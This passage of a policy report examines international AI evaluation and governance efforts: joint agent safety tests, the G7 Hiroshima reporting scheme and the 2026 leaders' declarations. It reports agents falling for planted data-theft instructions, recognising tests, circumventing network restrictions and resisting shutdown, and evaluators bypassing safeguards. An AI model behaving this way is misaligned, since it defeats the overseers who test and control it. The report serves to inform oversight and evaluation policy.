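| Kenya | Wrote ten new fraud tasks | Analysed results |
| Canada | – | Analysed results |

Singapore gave the tasks to two agents, one built on a large proprietary model (A) and one on a smaller open model (B). Some tasks were plainly malicious, and an agent passed only if it refused outright. In others, the user made a harmless request, but the agent had to ignore an instruction to steal data or money planted in a file or web page. A third group involved no malice but still carried risks. For example, an agent asked to post a set of tweets, one of which contained a password, passed if it left the password out or asked the user what to do.

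Human graders and two AI judges then read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning and every tool call. Model A passed 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of about 46 percent. Model B passed 14 to 35 percent, with a mean of about 23 percent. The best results for any type of risk were around 60 to 70 percent, compared with 99 percent in the earlier chatbot exercise.

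A low pass rate can make an agent look more dangerous than it was. Agents failed harmless tasks if they refused outright or, in the third group, if they could not operate their tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. Part of the apparent lack of safety was therefore a lack of skill, and a more capable agent could pass more of the harmless tasks while also completing more of the malicious ones. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each type of task, which would at least separate these effects.

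The AI judges did worse than they had with chatbots. One disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. They were usually too lenient. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. Some agents also detected that the test was artificial. One invented an identity, applied for a US social security number with it, and added a reminder to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

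In the cybersecurity strand, the British, European and Australian teams ran two open models, E and F, on puzzles in which an agent has to break into a system to find hidden text. One of the two puzzle sets was implemented by the American institute, which did not take part in the exercise. The teams changed one setting at a time to see which affected the score. The choice of puzzles had by far the largest effect. Changing the agent's instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Making the answers more random lowered Model E's score but not Model F's, perhaps because Model F had other settings that constrained its answers.

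The teams also let each agent try every puzzle ten times. On the easier set, Model F's success varied between attempts on 57 percent of the puzzles, and Model E's on 49 percent. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. This is a reason to be careful with the fraud results, which come from a single run for each model and language. With 156 tasks, a score would move by two points if three tasks turned out differently.

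Neither model did much better when allowed to read and write more tokens (the word fragments that models process), and returns diminished before a million tokens. This finding may already be out of date. The Network's 2026 guidance refers evaluators to later British work that found higher success rates on cyber tasks with larger token budgets.

### San Diego and the points of agreement

The Network's two main documents of 2026 are about method, and neither reports a fourth joint exercise. The first, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, grew out of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, which the American institute hosted alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The members published it on 12 February 2026, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

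They agreed on eight points. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it and publish enough about their method for others to repeat it. They should choose settings that suit the test's purpose, whether that is to draw out a model's best performance or to imitate ordinary use. Even on a small budget, they should check the quality of their work, for example by reading transcripts. They should report each test separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, state how uncertain the results are, and take different languages and cultures into account.

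Most of this is normal practice in experimental science. The points about settings, transcripts and languages match problems the institutes had run into in their own exercises, which is some evidence that the joint tests were useful. But the agreement sets no threshold at which a government should worry.

The members left five questions open. One is whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. Without one, a government can learn little from a high score on a chemistry benchmark about whether the AI model would help someone make a weapon. The other questions are what evaluators should prioritize when money and time are short, how much they should publish about dangerous capabilities, how flexible a standard report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it.

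### Seoul and the first guidance

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside another research conference, and completed their first best-practice guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Three members published their own answers to questions left over from February. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about details such as successful jailbreaks and data sets on biological or cyber weapons. France advised evaluators with few resources to ask first what decision a test will inform, and to start with quick tests. These are national papers, and the Network as a whole has not adopted them.

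The guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It addresses the problem from the pilot exercise. Evaluators should grade all answers the same way, but they may need different prompts for different models to find the most each model can do. To stop evaluators from tuning a test until it gives a flattering result, the guidance tells them to try out ideas on two to five questions, adjust their prompts on a separate set of roughly 70 to 80 percent, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score.

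It also covers models that cheat, for instance by looking up answers online, and models that behave differently because they recognise a test. It offers practical remedies for cheating, such as cutting off internet access, but much less for test recognition. Evaluators should report any case in which a model mentions being in a test, but a model may notice without mentioning it, and the members treat how to measure that as an open research question.

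The guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. Such tests are meant to reveal misbehaviour like that of OpenAI's agents in the incident that the Scientific Panel later examined, which took place while the members were preparing the guidance. The Network intends to turn to agents next. The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results, although in 2024 the members had named shared interpretation as one of their aims, so a government could follow every step and still have no agreed way to decide whether a score is alarming.

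### A name without "safety"

At the San Diego meeting, the members gave the Network its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out the word "safety", which the trade press noted in a headline, MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December 2025, attributes the change to a new focus that reflects "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust the foundation of progress.

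Britain had already changed its own institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in early 2025, and later that year the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) replaced the US AI Safety Institute. The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) groups these changes with the summits' move from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". According to the paper, each change had its own cause, but together they point away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release. The paper does not discuss the Network's own name, but its argument could easily be extended to it.

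The Network's work partly supports this reading. Its first exercise, held when "safety" was still in its name, used school mathematics, so measurement was a large part of its work from the start. But the next two exercises tested whether models would refuse harmful requests, while the 2026 guidance is mainly about capabilities. In the February document, the word "safety" appears only in the Network's former name.

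The American institute was more open about its aims, saying in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, as well as for high-quality measurement. It wants technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The founding statement, which the United States also signed, referred to AI that "benefits all of humanity". Every government pursues its interests in such bodies, but few technical agencies say so when they publish advice on testing. The Network may have changed its name to make it easier for the United States to stay, though no member has given this explanation.

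Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, considers the coordination increasingly nominal because the United States has left the joint tests. The United States is indeed missing from the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises, but it still plays a leading part in writing the testing method. NIST noted that the San Diego consensus reflected much of its own work, including a draft guide to automated benchmarks. The Network's July guidance builds on that guide and refers readers to it throughout.

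### Access, force and absent countries

The Network has no right to examine any company's models. Developers that give access before release do so through agreements with individual governments. In November 2024, for example, the American and British institutes reported on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet they had tested before its release, and both found they could routinely get around its safeguards. In May 2026 the American institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026). Rost points out that such access is voluntary and companies can withdraw it.

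Under the Network's mission statement, members may share results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate", so whoever holds the results decides whether other members see them. The joint exercises avoided this problem by using mostly open models. Open models are suitable for research on testing methods, but as a result the Network has published little about the most capable models, which are the reason governments set up these institutes.

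A bad test result does not oblige anyone to act. The institutes can tell a company that its safeguards fail, but the company can still release the model unless national law prevents it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the founding meeting that testing should be mandatory, but the members did not take on the task of requiring it. Their methods are most likely to gain legal force through a member that also regulates. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as NAAIMES notes, and EU regulators could use the Network's guidance to decide what those terms mean.

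China has never been a member. The day the Network's first meeting opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that, according to TIME, people thought was the first to rival OpenAI's best reasoning system. In a recorded message to the meeting, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, said the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road". The American institute now describes its purpose as countering authoritarian influence, so an invitation to Beijing seems very unlikely. Members can still test Chinese models that anyone can download, but they have no shared channel with the government that could make a Chinese developer fix a fault.

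India's absence from the Network is harder to explain, because India signed the ministers' statement in Seoul and the Network planned to meet at India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Neither the Network's announcements nor its guidance gives a reason.

The absence of some countries from the network affects the tests as well as the politics. The institutes have tested models in Mandarin, Hindi and Telugu with speakers from the member countries. In the second exercise, Canada tested Cantonese in the written form common in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some of the prompts intended to test malicious use invalid.

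## The G7's Hiroshima process and the OECD reporting scheme

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023. The G7 used the process to set out what developers of advanced AI should do. It relies on the developers to report how they do it, whereas the Network's members test models themselves. The G7 has no permanent staff, so the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the reporting.

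### What the G7 agreed in 2023

The G7's digital and technology ministers and their officials prepared the Hiroshima process texts under Japan's presidency. In a statement two days before the Bletchley summit, G7 leaders (2023) welcomed a list of 11 guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, and a code of conduct that turns those principles into more detailed instructions. On 1 December 2023 the ministers endorsed a wider package that includes the code and a set of principles for everyone who designs, deploys or uses AI (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements and Next Steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*).

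The first of the 11 actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains most of the material relevant to frontier risk. Under it, developers should test their systems at several points, especially before release, using independent outsiders as well as their own staff. The G7 listed seven kinds of risk for them to consider, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Another is a chain reaction that could harm "up to an entire city".

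After release, developers should watch for misuse and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. For every significant new system, they should publish a report on its capabilities and limits, the evaluations they ran and the red-teaming results. They should share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and other developers. They should also protect model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, against theft by hackers or insiders. The other actions concern risk management policies, watermarks, safety research, technical standards, personal data and copyright, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and disease.

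The G7's code of conduct specifies which dangers developers should look for, but not the level of danger at which they must withhold a model. Under the code, developers should not build or release systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", and each company can judge what is substantial. The code is voluntary, and the G7 described it as interim guidance while governments work out more lasting rules. The governments also promised to propose ways of monitoring whether companies follow it.

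### How the reporting works

G7 ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, in March 2024 committed to build that monitoring with the OECD's help. The OECD developed a questionnaire and tested it that summer with feedback from companies, academics and civil society groups. The G7 kept the final decision and approved the questionnaire in December 2024, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The scheme opened at the Paris summit in February 2025.

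Organisations volunteer to take part and answer the questions about themselves. Each must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so Chinese developers cannot report.

The original form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. In the first two, on risk and security, companies explain how they classify risks, how they test whether a model is ready to leave development, and how they protect its weights. Later sections cover public documentation, internal governance and incidents, labelling of AI-generated content, research, and benefits to society. Nearly all the questions are open-ended, with no minimum length for an answer.

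The organisation then attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes them in full. Under the OECD's rules, staff check before publication that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance" of the answers, so they would probably learn of a false one only from someone else, such as a journalist or an employee. They may privately ask for further information, and may remove an organisation from the scheme's public list of participants if its answers turn out to be inaccurate or it acts contrary to them.

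Organisations have to report again every year. On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the form, which is simpler for small businesses and covers AI agents. It has different questions for organisations that develop models, organisations that build applications on them and organisations that only use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it.

By 30 November 2026, the OECD's list had 60 reports from 44 organisations. Thirty-five of the organisations had reported in 2026. The other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had last reported more than a year earlier, which is one of the grounds for removal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported in both years. Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral have never reported, although Mistral pledged to.

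Ten of the 35 organisations in 2026 are French, up from none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, so recruiting by the French government probably explains much of the growth. The newcomers include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. A South Korean preparatory school has reported twice. This breadth may help to spread good habits, but it is little evidence about frontier AI, because only a handful of the 44 organisations build the most capable models.

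### One company's answers

OpenAI's first report under the scheme, *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), illustrates how much readers can learn from it. The section on risk evaluation begins by explaining how the company classifies risks. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on severe risks, a model that reaches "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" capability needs them before any further development. The company sorts other risks into those it accepts, those it must reduce and those it must avoid.

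When asked how it tests a model before release, OpenAI cited GPT-4o, which more than 100 outside red-teamers had tested. They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them, and worked with successive versions of the model over several months. OpenAI also named outside organisations that had tested its models: the American and British institutes, METR, and Apollo, a research group that tests whether models scheme against their users. It conceded that some risks are hard to quantify and that a risk score can become outdated as a model changes.

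These facts are useful, and a customer could compare them with another developer's, but the answers include no test results. OpenAI did not define "High" or "Critical" in the report, say what its red-teamers found, or explain whether an outside tester's objection could delay a release. For most of this, it referred readers to documents on its website.

In another section, OpenAI wrote that it ran sensitive tests in environments with restricted access, logging and monitoring, and that it monitored advanced agents in real time. About a year later, its agents got around network restrictions during training and evaluation, in the incident that the Scientific Panel examined. OpenAI's answer may have been accurate when it gave it. The questionnaire established that the controls existed but not how well they would work, and nobody at the OECD was responsible for checking.

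Anthropic put even less information in the form itself. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), seven of the eight answers on risk evaluation direct the reader to pages on the company's website, and the other is just "yes". Those pages may be more detailed than anything OpenAI wrote. But a company can change its website at any time, so the published report is a poor record of what Anthropic was doing in April 2025.

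### Whether the reports have changed what companies do

No published study has measured whether the code or the reports have changed how companies behave. The most thorough review is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations. It is based on all 24 reports filed by late November 2025, 110 survey responses, and interviews with people who had designed the scheme or might use it. The researchers recruited survey participants through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the responses may not be typical of the industry. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings.

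The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned, and few gave figures such as error rates. Some companies under heavy public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller ones, despite having more staff to write the answers. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the questionnaire had filled it in.

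The review also found that writing a report can help a company clarify who is responsible for what, find gaps in its policies and agree on terms across departments. These effects are plausible, and a small company with no risk policy might benefit a good deal. But the evidence comes from what participants and observers said, not from any comparison of a company's conduct before and after reporting.

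Two earlier studies have the same limitation. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations about their motives and found that they opposed any ranking or scoring of the reports. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks* summarised the first 20 reports. The OECD saw "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency" in the results. Twenty volunteers cannot establish such a shift, particularly since OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing much of the information elsewhere.

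A better study is now possible because 16 organisations reported in both 2025 and 2026. A researcher could compare their answers and check them against outside evidence, such as release dates and independent test findings. However, the OECD changed the questions between the two rounds, which makes the answers harder to compare.

### How seven governments reach more than sixty

Japan has worked hard to find supporters for the process outside the G7. In May 2024, its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced a Friends Group of supporting countries. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* put the group's initial membership at more than 49 countries and regions. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, alongside a Partners Community of 38 companies and international organisations, including the UN Development Programme.

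Delegates from 34 of the 66 met in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). They agreed on an action plan in which each participant chooses what to contribute. The plan of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) consists mainly of workshops, training courses and websites. For example, the World Bank and Japan offered an academy on AI skills, and Adobe proposed a seminar on labelling images. A workshop on large-scale risks, run by the European non-profit SaferAI, is the one item that deals directly with frontier AI. Several companies simply listed things they were already doing.

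Members of the Friends Group endorse the "spirit" of the process. They had no vote on the principles or the code, and joining gives them no vote on future changes. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 member countries whose companies were not eligible to use the reporting scheme, although the position of three EU members was unclear. The 13 included Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Cambodia. Ministers from Malaysia and Cambodia gave the keynote speeches in Tokyo two months later.

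OECD members outside the G7 have more influence. They helped to agree the OECD's 2019 AI principles, on which the G7 built its code, and they have a say in the OECD's work. The Global Partnership on AI gives a few more countries some influence. Canada, France and other governments launched it in 2020 as a separate body for joint projects on AI, and it merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. It then had 44 member countries, made up of the OECD's 38 members and six others, including Brazil, India and Singapore. According to the OECD, the partnership's ministers have since named wider participation in the Hiroshima reporting scheme as one of their priorities. Member countries can therefore influence how the scheme develops, but the code still belongs to the G7.

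| Group | Size | What it may decide | What it may only endorse or advise on |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 countries and the EU | The principles, the code and the original questionnaire | – |
| Global Partnership on AI | 44 countries (July 2024) | Priorities for its own work, including support for the reporting scheme | The principles and the code |
| Friends Group | 66 countries and regions (March 2026) | Its voluntary action plan | The principles, the code and the reporting scheme |
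| Partners Community | 38 organisations (March 2026) | Their own contributions to that plan | The principles, the code and the reporting scheme |

This arrangement has let the G7 spread a text without renegotiating it. Sixty-six governments would have taken much longer to agree on a code and might have produced a vaguer one. But support from the Friends Group is weak evidence of agreement, because a government can join without changing a law, spending money or asking any company to report.

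### Kananaskis in 2025

At their summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders of the G7 (2025) issued a statement called "AI for Prosperity". They committed to speeding up the use of AI in public services, helping small businesses adopt it, meeting its demand for energy, and widening access in developing countries "in line with the United Nations Global Digital Compact". The G7's standard phrase changed from "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in 2023 to "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI in Kananaskis.

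The best evidence that the G7 moved away from safety is a count by the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group. The group found that only eight of the 47 AI commitments made in Kananaskis recognised any risk, whereas 21 of 24 had dealt with risks at Canada's previous summit, in Charlevoix in 2018. It describes the change as deliberate. The fall from 88 percent to 17 percent is too large for the counting method to explain, even though the method gives a promise about office software the same weight as one about biological weapons.

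In the statement, the leaders justified the new emphasis by writing that the promise of AI depends on people using it, that many small firms have yet to start, and that developing countries fear being left behind. They also presented trust as a condition of adoption and said they would turn the Hiroshima principles into "concrete tools" for small businesses. This answers part of the criticism, since a firm that buys an AI system needs some assurance that it works. But a small business cannot find out whether the model behind its software could help someone attack a power grid, and making customers more confident does not make such a model safer.

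### Evian in 2026

A year later, frontier models were again near the top of the G7's agenda. In Paris on 29 May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) agreed a declaration with commitments on AI safety, AI adoption, digital resilience and efficiency, and children's online safety. They also reaffirmed support for the Hiroshima process and its reporting scheme, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*.

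Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, describes two shocks that changed the leaders' priorities before they met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. One was the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exposed weaknesses in government and corporate cybersecurity. The other was a US restriction on frontier models a few days before the summit, though accounts of it differ. Kirton describes an executive order that barred people connected to other countries, including G7 members, from the best American models. According to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice.

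On the last day, the leaders held a working session with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies. Every G7 member had at least one company there, and India had one too. Developers that the Hiroshima code is meant to guide were thus helping to set the agenda of the governments that wrote it. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, describes the executives as "quasi-diplomatic players, almost on a level with national leaders".

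In their text, as Bitter quotes it, the leaders agreed on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, and on sharing data. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve the exchange of information about frontier models. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that financial officials and regulators will study how such models affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models.

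The G7 returned to frontier risk, but mainly to address cybersecurity and access to American models. The promise of common standards is closest to the aims of 2023, but it overlaps with the work of the Network, in which every G7 government already takes part. The Network has spent two years comparing test methods, and the G7 would waste time by starting again with a different group of experts.

Kirton is optimistic about such promises. By his figures, G7 members complied on average with 91 percent of their digital commitments from Kananaskis, and the United States with 84 percent. These figures measure whether governments kept their own promises, mostly about adoption, so they provide little evidence of whether the G7 can restrain a company or agree on a test.

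After the summit, in remarks published by the G7 Research Group, French president Emmanuel Macron said that partner countries, including India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, had helped to coordinate the summit's work "from start to finish". The host chooses such guests, and the next host can choose others. China had no part in the arrangements on AI, and Bitter considers this the main weakness in any G7 claim to speak for the world. China belongs to the G20, where Britain plans to seek common safety standards in 2027.

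## Two leaders' declarations of autumn 2026

Leaders signed two declarations on frontier AI outside the G7 in autumn 2026. Norway and Finland organised the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September, and France followed with the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security in November. The Call consists of requests, many of them to companies and governments that had not signed it. The governments and nine AI companies that signed the Paris Declaration made promises of their own.

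### How the Call came about

By mid-September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was already in close contact with other leaders about AI, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). The week before, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had warned publicly about how fast AI was developing. Støre said that if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products, "we" would have stepped in. Five days after the interview appeared, the Call was on the Finnish president's website with 22 names under it.

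The comparison with arms makers also shows why Støre needed other leaders. A government usually licenses its arms industry and is often its main customer, so it can intervene. Norway has no such power over Anthropic or OpenAI, which are American companies.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is about 240 words long. The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained access to real systems without permission. This description fits the incident with OpenAI's agents well, and the Scientific Panel published its brief on that incident the same day. The leaders wanted AI to stay under human control and within international law, with stronger oversight that did not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. That last condition probably mattered to signatories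 such as Kenya and South Africa.

Finland's President Alexander Stubb said in a press release that countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperating was the right choice. Støre went further than the Call he had signed, saying that the most advanced models should develop only at a pace that lets people keep control of them. The Call contains no request to slow down, and would probably have had fewer signatures with one.

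### Requests to companies and governments

The leaders first asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory" testing before release and independent evaluation. Only a law or a regulator can make testing mandatory in any useful sense, because a company can drop its own requirement whenever it likes. Each government that signed could have promised to propose such a law at home, but the text contains no such promise.

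The passage on access is more useful. Companies currently decide how much of a model an outside tester may see, and the leaders asked them to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". That is the right standard, but someone would still have to decide what counts as sufficient for each kind of test. An evaluator testing a model for hidden intentions needs more access than one testing its knowledge of chemistry.

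In their second set of requests, the leaders asked governments and regional organisations such as the EU to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Because the signatories are themselves governments, they can carry out much of this. Many of them need the access to expertise and evaluation. Of the 20 countries on the first list, four belong to the Network of testing institutes in their own right and eight more take part through the EU. The other eight, including Norway, South Africa and Türkiye, are outside the Network, and the leaders did not ask it to admit them.

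### The proposed international institution

In their most ambitious request, the leaders asked the UN's member states to build on existing international mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds.

Setting standards is the most familiar of these functions. The Network has already agreed on parts of how to test a model, and the new institution could start from that work. It would also have to address how much danger to allow, a question the Network has avoided.

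Verification means checking that a company or a state is doing what it promised. The word "enable" leaves open who would do the checking. The institution could employ its own inspectors, or it could approve methods and evaluators for states to use in checking each other. The second option would be closer to what Amodei had in mind when he spoke to the Security Council two days later. It is cheaper and easier for governments to accept, but it works only if the country that hosts a laboratory lets the evaluators in.

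A capability threshold is a level of ability at which governments agree that a model needs a special response. An example would be the ability to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Before anyone can convene states over a crossed threshold, governments have to define it, a laboratory has to test models against it, and someone has to report the result. None of this is in place, although ministers at the 2024 Seoul summit promised to work on thresholds. A model's developer would usually be the first to learn that it has crossed a threshold, and may have commercial reasons not to report it.

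The leaders did not say what states could do once they had met. A fixed trigger would still be an improvement, because governments would no longer have to decide each time whether a development deserves a meeting. The Security Council discussed frontier AI in September because France held the presidency that month and chose the subject, and another country might have chosen a different one.

Stubb was less tentative in the press release than in the Call, and encouraged UN members to create international bodies with these abilities. But the signatories did not commit to submitting a proposal, funding an institution or finishing by a set date. The General Assembly could set up an advisory body by resolution, as it did with the Scientific Panel. A body whose staff could enter laboratories would need the consent of the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. That same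 week, the American delegate told the Security Council that his government opposed any new global structure to constrain AI.

### Who signed the Call

The first list, dated 21 September, has 22 signatories: the president of the European Commission and representatives of Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

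The Dutch government published the Call a day later with 21 countries and the Commission. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. France's absence made a headline in the French trade press, in Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Press reports two days later counted 22 countries, including France. The Call remains open to leaders of other countries.

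No permanent member of the Security Council supported the Call at its launch, and neither did either of the two countries where most frontier developers are based. The signatories mainly use frontier AI that others build. They have good reason to ask for oversight, since an escaped agent or a cyberattack can reach them from abroad, but they have little direct power over the developers. Their influence comes mostly from their markets, of which the EU's is by far the largest.

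Britain was absent, although in the same week, according to Stanciuc, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Britain may have seen little reason to join someone else's plan when it had its own, though it did join the French one in November.

### The meeting in Paris

French president Emmanuel Macron had been working towards a joint text for some months. SecurityWeek reported that at the G7 meeting in Evian in June, he urged the other leaders to regulate advanced AI together, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an "international forum" where countries could draw up guardrails. Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials saw frontier models as potentially dangerous, but called their restrictions on foreign users "strictly nationalist".

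On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a conference on international cooperation, Macron brought together about 50 people in Paris and by video. They included heads of government, researchers, Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, but the United States did not sign the call. Neither did China, Google or Meta. Only the signatories made commitments, although Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained them from everyone.

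It is hard to say exactly who did. On the day, the Prime Minister of Canada published a list of six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. One of the four was LawZero, the AI safety organisation of Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the Scientific Panel. The others were SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French foreign policy institute.

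The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. It omits the civil society organisations and Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list. The Dutch page gives no reason for either change.

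The wording also differs between versions. In the Dutch version and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version omits verification. This omission matters because the Call's signatories wanted a new institution to make verification possible, among other things. Officials were apparently still settling both the text and the list as they published them.

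Only a few of the nine companies compete to build the most capable models. Synthesia, for example, makes videos with AI presenters, and Black Forest Labs is known for image generators. But the list includes OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that matter most. Macron could not get the American government to sign, so he got promises directly from American companies, something the Call's organisers did not have.

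### What the Paris signatories promised

The Paris signatories grouped their commitments under evaluation, accountability and incident reporting. Under each heading, they made some firm promises and used softer wording for the rest. If a signatory "commits" to do something, others can later quote that wording against it, but it has promised hardly anything if it only "recognizes the value of" doing it.

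| Subject | Firm promises | Softer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and risk management | Establish a common framework; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a public repository | The Network "can play" a role; the repository "could" include red-teaming protocols and stress-test results |
| Accountability | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build shutdown mechanisms | Developers support independent evaluation "as appropriate"; governments "recognize the need" for clear liability law |
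| Incidents and early warning | Share information and warnings; governments offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | All "recognize the value of" stronger incident reporting and of exploring a cooperation mechanism |

The common evaluation framework would cover misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would also cover dangers from models that act more independently or pursue goals their makers did not intend, up to and including loss of control. This is the most explicit language on frontier risk in any leaders' text since Seoul.

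The signatories will have to decide how flexible their standard format for publishing findings should be, a question the Network left open in February. They avoided the harder question of how much to publish about dangerous capabilities by promising only "non-sensitive" findings. They did not say who will decide what is sensitive, or who will run the repository and pay for it. If the repository is built, small countries and outside researchers could use it to compare results that are now scattered across company websites.

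### Shutdown and accountability

The developers' strongest promise is to build fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down their models "during training and internal use" as well as after release. OpenAI's agents broke into other systems while the company was still training and evaluating them, so a rule that took effect at release would have come too late. The Call's request for testing before release has the same weakness.

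The promise covers only operations within the developer's control. Once a company such as Mistral publishes a model's weights, other people can run copies that the company cannot turn off. The developers also did not say what would trigger a shutdown, who in the company could order one, or how an outsider could confirm that the mechanism works. Outside confirmation is important because some AI systems have resisted attempts to shut them down, as the Scientific Panel reported.

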